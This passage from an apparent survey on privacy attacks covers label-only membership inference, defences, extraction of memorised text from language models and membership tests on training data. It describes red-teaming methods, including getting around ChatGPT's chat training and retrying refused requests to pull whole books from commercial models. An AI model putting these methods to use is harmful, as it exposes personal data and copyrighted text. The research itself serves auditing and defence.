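Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per record, which they priced at 25 cents. Checking 10,000 candidates would take 25 million queries and cost $2,500. They also tried a cruder method, which adds random noise to many copies of the record and counts how often the label stays the same. This did better than HopSkipJump with fewer than 300 queries, and it works on tables of yes-or-no answers if the attacker flips some answers at random. The method that needs the fewest queries uses a few shifted or rotated copies of an image. With three to nine queries, it beat the simplest attack by three or four percentage points.

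The simplest attack calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly, which takes one query. Among equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

The table compares this baseline with an attack given all the scores and one given only labels. The label-only attack uses boundary distance for the handwritten digits and 10,000 noisy copies of each record for the other data.

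| Data | One-query baseline | Full scores | Labels only | Full scores, with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Shopping | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 50.0% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| Census | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 50.0% |

MemGuard made no difference to the baseline or the label-only attack. With MemGuard in place, the attack that uses full scores did no better than guessing, and so did worse than the one-query baseline, even though the scores still showed the predicted label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when an attack that uses the scores does much worse than the baseline, because the defence has then blocked that particular attack without removing the leak.

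The extra queries add 20 percentage points on the shopping records and nothing on the census records. On CIFAR-100, the boundary-distance attack was 88.0% accurate, compared with 88.1% for the attack using full scores, but the baseline alone reached 83.5%. That baseline implies a gap of 67 points between training and test accuracy, so the model was severely overfitted. Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately chose such models to test whether labels are enough where attacks using scores were already known to work.

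Label-only attacks sometimes beat score-based ones in these tests because they used thousands of queries per record, while the score-based attacks used one. An attacker who had the scores and also queried altered copies of each record should do at least as well as one who had only labels.

Li and Zhang removed the need for similar data or shadow models. They set the threshold by measuring the boundary distance of 100 images made of random pixels, which were certainly not in the training set. They reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Results levelled off after about 2,500 queries, but 131 queries were enough to reach 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 for the most overfitted models. On a less overfitted CIFAR-10 model, MemGuard reduced the area for an attack that uses confidence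 scores from 0.87 to 0.52, but left the boundary attack at 0.87.

Their second method, the transfer attack, never sends the record in question to the service. The attacker has the service label a separate set of similar data, trains a copy on those labels, and checks how well the copy predicts the record's label. Members of the service's training set tended to have a lower loss on the copy too, although the copy was not trained on them. The attack clearly beat the one-query baseline on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, but not on CIFAR-100 or a set of faces, for which the attacker had relatively less data.

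Both groups reported averages over equal numbers of members and non-members, which are a poor guide to how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks usually need many queries and tend to catch few members at low false-positive rates. Part of the reason may be that they measure the distance to the decision boundary poorly. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), the usual HopSkipJump search misses the nearest boundary for more than half of the images. Searching towards every other label first, then continuing towards the closest one, fixed this for almost all of them and caught more members at low false-positive rates.

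### Defences that change the model

Since the labels themselves leak information, a defence has to change what the model learns. One option is L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss. This keeps the parameters small and makes it harder for the model to fit individual records.

Shokri and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved both privacy and accuracy. On the shopping records, λ = 0.001 reduced the accuracy of the attack with full scores from 92% to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. A larger penalty, λ = 0.01, brought the attack close to guessing, at 53%, but lowered the model's accuracy to 63%, three points below its accuracy with no penalty. On the hospital records, a penalty large enough to reduce the attack's accuracy to 52% also cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

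Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only strong L2 regularization and differentially private training consistently worked against label-only attacks. They were also the only two defences that protected even unusual records, but both substantially reduced the model's accuracy. Differentially private training limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise during training, which gives a mathematical bound on what the model can reveal about any one record. When the researchers weakened the private training enough to match the accuracy of an undefended model, that bound became practically meaningless. Li and Zhang likewise found that only strong settings reduced the leak, and that these made the model much less accurate.

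Other ways of reducing overfitting were less reliable. Training on shifted copies of each image raised one model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%, but also made the attack that queries shifted copies more successful, because the model had learned those copies too. Training a model against a membership classifier that uses its scores brought the attack with full scores to within three points of guessing, but label-only attacks still did significantly better because the gap between training and test accuracy had barely narrowed.

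Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, train the model to be less confident and then lower the confidence scores in every reply without changing the label. They report a better balance between privacy and accuracy than seven earlier defences. Only the training step can help against an attacker who uses only the labels.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the best compromise by starting with a model already trained on other data and applying differentially private training only to the sensitive records. This reduced the leak with little loss of accuracy, but the owner needs a suitable set of non-sensitive data. In their experiments, they trained the model on CIFAR-100 first and then on CIFAR-10, which contains very similar photographs. A hospital with an unusual kind of record may have no comparable data.

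## Recovering memorised text by sampling many times, 2020 to 2026

Language models copy a small share of their output word for word from their training data, and hiding their confidence scores doesn't prevent this. The copies are rare in ordinary use, but a client can collect thousands or millions of replies, and each one is another chance to find copied text.

Before 2020, researchers had extracted training text only from small models in artificial set-ups, or when they already knew most of the secret. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, had memorized some passages completely. Many had assumed that large models were safe because they hardly overfit, and GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on new text.

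### Generate, rank and check

Their attack on GPT-2 had three steps:

1. **Generate.** They sampled 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third of these started from nothing. Another third used a very high temperature for the first 20 tokens, to reach unusual openings, and then a normal one, so that the model could follow a memorized passage to its end. The rest began with a few words from a web page.
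2. **Rank.** They sorted the passages by several signs of memorization and removed near-duplicates.
3. **Check.** They picked 1,800 candidates from near the top of the rankings and searched the web for each by hand. OpenAI then compared the candidates with the training data.

The simplest sign of memorization is low perplexity, which means that the model gave the tokens high probabilities on average:

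$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11.

When perplexity alone was used to select 100 candidates from passages generated without a prompt, only 9 were memorized, because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to dull text, such as one phrase repeated over and over. The loss-threshold attack on classifiers failed for a similar reason, and the remedy is similar. The attacker compares the model with a second predictor that handles dull text equally well but has not memorized the rare passages. This predictor can be a smaller version of GPT-2 or zlib, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. With prompts taken from web text and zlib as the comparison, 67 of 100 candidates were memorized.

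Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 different memorised passages, a third of the candidates. Many were news stories, software licences or error logs, but 46 passages, not counting news stories, named individuals, and 16 gave private people's contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one document in the training data.

### From hundreds of passages to millions

Manual checking limited that result more than the model did. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the checking. They prompted nine open models, all with published training data, with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and had each generate a billion tokens. They then searched for the output in a sorted index of the training data, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

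Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to such matches. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences, but these overlap, so there are far fewer separate passages. For models whose makers had not published the training data, the researchers searched nine terabytes of web text instead and found rates of 0.03% to 0.85%.

More sampling kept recovering new memorised text, but with diminishing returns. When the researchers generated 500 times as much output from the open model GPT-Neo 6B, they found about 50 times as many memorised sequences, over 30 million. Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model, produced new memorised text faster at first but began repeating itself sooner, so a short test can give the wrong ranking of models by how much memorised text can be extracted.

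ChatGPT at first looked much safer. When Nasr and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to continue random snippets, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of a match. They then found a way around its training as a chat assistant, and the rate rose about 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest of which was over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

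Those counts are probably too low, because the nine terabytes do not cover everything OpenAI used. A manual web search found matches for 150 of 494 outputs, while the automatic check found 70. More queries would also have recovered more, since over 93% of the passages had turned up only once. The researchers estimated that the total was at least 1.5 million 50-token sequences, and thought it was more likely to be in the hundreds of millions. They based the larger figure on the assumption that ChatGPT would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo, which nobody outside OpenAI could check.

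The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and thanked the company for working with them to mitigate it. Their method did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

Blocking one kind of prompt does not remove memorised text from the model, and an ordinary test may not reveal that the text is still there. The researchers took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already produced and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related model without the conversational training completed 75%.

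### The odds over many attempts

Suppose a model produces a certain passage with probability p each time it receives a certain prompt. The chance that n independent attempts all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To reach a chance of P, the attacker needs

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

The probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. The table shows this for passages of 50 tokens.

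| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 |

At a probability of 0.5 per token, the attacker would need about 2.6 quadrillion attempts. Repeated sampling therefore helps only with text the model has at least partly memorised, and only if the replies can vary.

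In the standard test of memorization, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether the next 50 tokens match, using a single attempt at a temperature of zero. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed instead measuring how many attempts it takes to extract the passage with a given probability at an ordinary temperature.

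A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely it is to generate a passage without drawing thousands of samples. The tester runs the model once over the real passage and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The researchers compared this calculation with 1,000 actual samples for each of 250 passages, and the two agreed. A client who receives only text has to estimate the likelihood by sampling.

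The passages in the table would all pass the standard test at the first attempt, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely one. A passage fails the test if even one of its tokens is only the model's second most likely. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B's most likely token was correct 36 times in a row, but the 37th correct token ranked second, and the output no longer matched the passage from that point. At an ordinary temperature, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

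The researchers compared the standard test with repeated sampling on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in Pythia's training data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the standard test extracted 1.3% of the test passages from the emails, while unlimited sampling would extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The standard test can overstate the risk from an attacker who makes only a few attempts. If each passage must be extracted with 99.9% certainty, the smaller model's sampled rate reaches 1.3% only after about 170 attempts per passage. A developer who reports only the standard test understates what a persistent attacker could recover and may overstate what an ordinary customer would see.

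### Whole books from downloadable models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this measure to examine 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average.

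Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books in its training data, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter*, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4%. Both novels were in Books3, so we can learn very little about any one book from an average over the collection.

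These measurements do not provide a practical way to copy a book, because someone using 50-token prompts would already need half the text and might have to pick the right continuation out of 1,000 replies. Cooper and colleagues therefore used a different method for *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama the first few letters of the book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used each piece of output as part of the next prompt. They tracked the eight most likely continuations at each step instead of sampling, and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. This reproduced the 304-page book almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

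### Whole books from commercial services

A customer of a commercial service usually cannot see the probabilities or control the search in this way. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025. They supplied a book's opening sentence or two, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. They circumvented safeguards on some services, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when simply asked.

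The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* book. The costs cover the requests to continue but not the preliminary attempts.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
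| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, which can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each service, and each row reports a single run, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. By the formula for repeated attempts, if a model refused a request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of getting at least one answer.

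The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the services.

### Post-training data and gap-filling models

Books enter a model during pre-training, when it learns from huge amounts of general text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often with examples that competitors would like to have. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered such examples from OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Their prompt contained only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation. These markers normally first appear in post-training,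 so the model tends to continue with the kind of question that followed them there.

The researchers first compared 100,000 outputs with the post-training examples letter by letter and found almost no matches. They then generated a million outputs and compared them by meaning, using an embedding model. They estimate that comparing letters misses at least nine-tenths of the extractable data. In one case, the output and the training example shared an arithmetic question, its answer and its garbled notation, but had different wrong answer options. Their letter-based similarity was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while their similarity in meaning was 0.99.

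Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of copying than 50 identical tokens. A model that has learned to write school exercises may produce one much like a training example without having memorised it. Barbero and colleagues also chose their similarity threshold of 0.95 by inspecting examples. The garbled notation is stronger evidence, since a model would be unlikely to produce the same flaw independently. The attack does not transfer directly to commercial services because clients normally cannot control the markers.

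Diffusion language models start from a text with blanks and fill these in over several steps, in any order. The formula for repeated attempts still works, but p is now the product of each token's probability at the step when the model fills it in, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

Diffusion language models use the text on both sides of a gap, so testing them with only the beginning of a passage misses much of what they have memorised. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) gave models 50 tokens of a 100-token passage in different arrangements. Showing 25 tokens at each end extracted up to three times as many exact passages as showing the first 50.

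Wang and Asokan also considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, such as court-released emails with the personal details blacked out. Filling in only the redacted parts recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of those details as prompting with the text before them. One diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, leaked 40.5% of the email addresses. A conventional model of similar size leaked 35.9% when prompted with only the preceding text, but it leaked more than LLaDA when the attacker also used the text after the gap to choose among several guesses. Wang and Asokan had trained the models on 10,000 emails, repeating the set five times to make sure there was leakage to measure, so their figures do not show how much a diffusion model leaks from its original training data.

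### How much the extractor must already know

The measurements by Hayes and Cooper are better understood as audits by someone who has the text than as attacks, because an attacker who needs half of a document to recover the other half is not much of a threat to its privacy.

The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT did not prompt the model with the text they recovered, except perhaps for a few opening words. Nasr and colleagues compared random prompts with the real beginnings of training passages on GPT-Neo 6B. The model completed 5,010 passages when given their real beginnings. Random prompts recovered 1,799 of these, or 36%, over several hundred billion tokens of output, plus another 618 that the model had failed to complete from the real beginning. Knowing the beginning helps, but an attacker can recover many passages without it. However, random prompts cannot target a particular person's records.

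The attacker also has to tell which outputs are memorised text. Researchers can look up each output in the training data or in a large collection of web text, but private records don't appear in public collections. Ranking the outputs narrows the search, as it did for GPT-2. An attacker can also test some secrets directly, for example by trying to use a credit card number. The next section covers the separate problem of deciding whether a text was in the training data when the model has not reproduced it.

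Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an attacker who knows only the subject of the training data. They gave existing models extra training on about 5,000 mathematics questions, which stood in for contributions from the public. They then asked the models for questions on some 400 topics and collected about 40,000 replies. From one model, this recovered about 120 of the training questions (2.4%) almost word for word. The number rose to about 450 (8.8%) when the attacker had also planted 50 specially written examples in the training data. The best filter they tried missed most of the planted examples.

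### Chance matches and copies from elsewhere

With enough attempts, a model might produce a sentence from a document it has never seen. Nasr and colleagues set a 50-token minimum to avoid counting such coincidences as memorisation. They compared news articles with older training sets and found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, then doubled that length to be safe.

Hayes and colleagues ran their test on 10,000 emails that were not in Pythia's training data. They required a 90% chance of extraction within 500,000 attempts. Of the unseen emails, 0.3% met that standard, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Chance matches are therefore a small problem even at 500,000 attempts, and a negligible one at a few hundred.

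The book studies had stricter controls. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on a novel published after its training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, while their threshold for extraction was one in a thousand. Ahmed and colleagues tested the four commercial models on a novel from July 2025, and none could continue even its opening.

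A single extracted passage shows that a text was in the training data, but not which copy it came from. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It still completed a few passages from one such book, because the book quotes the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had memorized those passages, probably from other sources. Which copy it was matters in a copyright case about how a company obtained a book, but matters less for privacy, since a passage that many websites quote was not a secret.

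### From public books to private records

Popular books are among the easiest texts to extract, because the web contains many copies of their passages. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the training data. A medical letter may appear only once, so the *Harry Potter* results are a poor guide to how easily it could be extracted.

The GPT-2 study comes closer, since some of its text was in only one document, although a string can occur many times in the same document. The Enron emails are closer still because they are real workplace correspondence, and even the standard test extracted 1% to 3% of the sampled passages. But email threads tend to quote earlier messages, which adds repetition.

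Private data is perhaps most likely to enter a model through fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own records. Such data sets are small, and training usually repeats each record several times. Furukawa and Oprea trained on the mathematics questions in their experiment three times. These were public questions standing in for private data, as is usual in this research, because publishing an attack on real patients' records would expose those records.

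A company that holds such records has both the text and the model's probabilities, so it needs no substitutes and can run the calculation that Hayes and colleagues describe on every record, with one pass through the model for each. This gives the number of attempts an attacker would need with a given prompt. A different prompt may extract the same record in far fewer attempts, as happened with ChatGPT, so a high number does not prove that the record is safe.

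## Testing whether a text was in a language model's training data

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her manuscript can test for this with membership inference, even if she can't get the model to reproduce the text. She checks whether the probabilities the model assigns to the manuscript look more like those it assigns to training text or to new text.

Testing for membership in the training data worked on many classifiers because they overfitted and an attacker could afford to train shadow models, which imitate the target, for comparison. Developers train large language models on billions or trillions of tokens and typically go through the data about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Training even one shadow model of that size would cost more than most attackers can spend.

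The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear, because documents quote and repeat one another. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured this overlap in the Pile, a public collection of training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article from outside the training set also appeared inside it. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%.

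### Scoring a sentence

The simplest score is the average loss, the mean of −log p over the text's tokens, which is the logarithm of the perplexity used in the GPT-2 attack. A low loss hints at membership, but dull text has one too. Other scores try to correct for this:

- The reference score subtracts the loss under a second model.
- The zlib score divides the loss by the text's compressed size.
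- The neighbourhood score subtracts the average loss of slightly altered copies.
- Min-k% averages only the k% least likely tokens, because a new text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words.

The table shows the loss for an invented sentence, "The lighthouse keeper collects antique spoons", calculated from invented probabilities for a target model and a reference model.

| Token | Target probability | Target −log p | Reference probability | Reference −log p |
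|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| lighthouse | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| keeper | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| collects | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| antique | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| spoons | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 2.61 | | 3.11 |

The loss is 2.61, so the reference score is 2.61 − 3.11 = −0.50. If k is a third, Min-k% uses only "lighthouse" and "collects" and comes to 4.26.

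The target model gives the whole sentence 20 times the probability that the reference model does. It may have trained on this sentence or on similar ones, or it may be better at predicting text in general. To interpret the score, the tester has to compare it with the scores of texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be. Finding a fair set of these texts has proved harder than computing the scores.

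### Old pages against new pages

Many early successes were on a test set called WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. A model released between those dates could have trained only on the older pages. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then built a classifier that never queried a model. Using only the words on a page, it identified 94.7% of the members at the same false-positive rate. Even checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%. With methods like these, which don't query the model, they beat the best published attacks on eight test sets.

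A blind classifier's success means that the test can't rule out that the attacks were picking up on dates, though it doesn't prove that they were. Two experiments suggest that dates did matter. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) deleted the years from WikiMIA, and the area under the ROC curve for one leading attack fell from 0.82 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Duan and colleagues instead added a difference in dates. On a model with 12 billion parameters, their reference score reached only 0.579 when the Wikipedia members and non-members came from the same period, but rose to 0.796 when they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards.

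Two sets of texts can be distinguishable even if their dates are close. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

### Fairer tests

Duan and colleagues tested all five scores on the Pythia models, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. For the largest model, the areas ranged from 0.511 to 0.558 on the Pile as a whole. GitHub code was the only one of seven kinds of text on which any score's area exceeded 0.6.

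The scores also depend on exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each of a set of training texts. At a threshold that flagged 10% of texts outside the training set as training data, the loss score flagged none of the altered texts. An attacker with a slightly wrong copy of a leaked memo would conclude that the memo was not in the training data, even if it was.

Cleaning up the test data can itself introduce bias. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the area for the loss score on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. On GitHub, the area for the zlib score rose from 0.690 to 0.908. The filter had selected non-members that were unlike the training data, which made them easier for the attacks to distinguish from members. Duan and colleagues advised against using such a filter to alter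 benchmarks, but later papers reported results on the filtered set.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, split members from non-members more cleanly by using copies of Pythia models saved partway through training. They counted texts used before that point as members and texts used later as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance, and blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. With about 1,000 texts in each group, the test could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points. It also left out the reference score, which had done best for Duan and colleagues.

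Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary where they could, and a blind classifier averaged 0.50. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores, reached the highest average area over all the data, 0.68. It averaged only 0.59 on the general text used in pre-training but scored 0.78 on data from a later training stage, mainly because curated maths problems were much easier to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the areas changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's margin over guessing.

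### Thousands of models for comparison

These scores might be weak only because they skip the compute-intensive part of the likelihood-ratio attack, which compares the target with many models trained with and without the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) included this step in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Most attacks used 128 reference models of the target's size, each trained on a random half of the available texts.

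The attack clearly beat guessing, which would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.5. For models trained on a single pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the area ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend from small models to large ones. Increasing the number of reference models from four to 64 raised the area from 0.594 to 0.678, but going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%.

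Training repeatedly on the same data made more difference. For one model with 140 million parameters, the score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. This suggests that fine-tuning a model on the same few records many times exposes them more than pre-training would.

Even the attack's highest-confidence classifications were often wrong. Half the texts in the pool were members, and of the 1,000 that the attack ranked highest, 713 were. If only one candidate in ten had been a member, the same true and false positive rates would mean that about 22% of the texts flagged were members. Many members had close to an even chance of being detected, and changing the order of the training data could change whether the attack detected them.

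An outsider would find it very hard to run this attack on a commercial model, because training 128 reference models takes about 128 times the computing power used to train the target. The attacker would also need to know the target's design and have data similar to its training data.

Pooling evidence from many texts takes far fewer resources. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents. Suppose a score has an area under the ROC curve of 0.55 on single documents, with bell-shaped distributions of equal width for members and non-members. Averaging the score over 100 independent documents, all members or all non-members, raises the area to about 0.90. This could help a newspaper with a large archive, but not a person with one letter. Pooling also amplifies any bias,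 so the newspaper would need comparison articles from the same period that it knew the developer had not used.

### When the service returns only text

A client who receives only text cannot compute these scores but can estimate them by sampling. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) gave the model the start of a text, sampled several continuations and measured how much they overlapped with the real continuation. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used a similar method and found that newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, were harder to attack than older ones.

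Once a model gets a word wrong in a long continuation, it is continuing its own text instead of the one under test. Yi and Li (2026) avoided this in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* by sampling one word at a time, always starting from the real text.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turned these samples into an estimated likelihood:

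1. For each word in the text, send the model everything before it and ask for the next word M times.
2. Estimate the word's probability from how often it comes back, with partial credit for words of similar meaning.
3. Take the logarithm of each estimate and average over the whole text.
4. Repeat the process with a set of known non-members placed before the text, then with a set of known members, and compare the results.

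The partial credit in step 2 comes from an embedding model, which measures the similarity of two words as a number, cos, that equals 1 for identical words:

$$\hat{p}(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(x_i,\hat{x}_{ij})-1}{\tau}\right)$$

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the j-th word the model returned, and τ controls how generous the partial credit is.

Suppose a client sends "The lighthouse keeper collects antique" ten times and gets "spoons" once, "forks" twice and unrelated words the other seven times. With τ = 0.1, "spoons" counts as 1. If its similarity to "forks" is 0.8, each "forks" counts as e⁻², or about 0.135, and the unrelated words count for almost nothing. The estimate is (1 + 0.27)/10, or about 0.127.

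Smoothing matters most when the right word never appears. A word with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of being absent from ten replies. Exact counting would then give it a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Niu and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but without smoothing such a word would still dominate the average. With smoothing, two "forks" and no "spoons" would give "spoon" an estimated probability of about 0.027.

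Step 4 combines the three averages into one score:

$$S = \frac{\widehat{LL}_{\text{non-member}} - \widehat{LL}_{\text{member}}}{\widehat{LL}_{0}}$$

Each term is an average log probability, and the subscript shows which texts came before the tested text, with 0 for none. If the averages are −3.0, −2.4 and −2.5, the score is (−3.0 − (−2.4))/(−2.5) = 0.24. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data, because putting unfamiliar text first tends to lower a member's probability more than a non-member's.

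The sampling works reasonably well. On WikiMIA, with 100 samples per word and no added texts, the estimated likelihood gave areas under the ROC curve between 0.554 and 0.620 for a Pythia model, depending on the length of the text, compared with 0.600 to 0.652 for the true probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore withholds little of this signal from a client who can send enough queries.

Niu and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025, using ten samples per word. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 67.3% of members on GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, an average of 42.0%. Each test took about 240,000 requests and cost between $78 and $267, or roughly 30 cents to $1.10 per 32-word text.

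The test behind these results has the same flaw as WikiMIA, which makes them less striking. Niu and colleagues took their texts from a set that Yi and Li assembled. Its members are Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are events added more than eight years later, between March and September 2025. A model might well give lower probabilities to text about 2025 simply because the names and events are new to it, whether or not it had trained on the older pages. Niu and colleagues do not report how a blind classifier performs on these texts. The sample was also small, with 120 members and 120 non-members, so a 5% false-positive rate means about six false alarms.

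The added texts make the problem worse because the known members are old pages and the known non-members are new ones, so the score may partly measure when a text was written. On WikiMIA, adding both sets of pages raised the area for the Pythia model from 0.588 to 0.848 on the shortest texts. With correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub instead, the area was only 0.565. Niu and colleagues conclude that the added texts must come from a similar domain. That is plausible, but one would also expect this result if much of the improvement came from the difference in dates.

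Their other test set is the one that Duan and colleagues had filtered for low overlap. On its Wikipedia texts, the attack's area under the curve was 0.655 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The plain loss score, computed from the true probabilities, reached 0.664 on the same texts, whereas Duan and colleagues had measured 0.514 for it on the unfiltered texts. So neither test establishes that the method can detect membership in a commercial model's pre-training data.

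### Quizzing the model

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, questioned the target model instead of estimating probabilities. They had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record, on details such as a film's rating or a news story's author. They classified a record as training data if the target model answered at least two correctly. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.873 across six models and four data sets.

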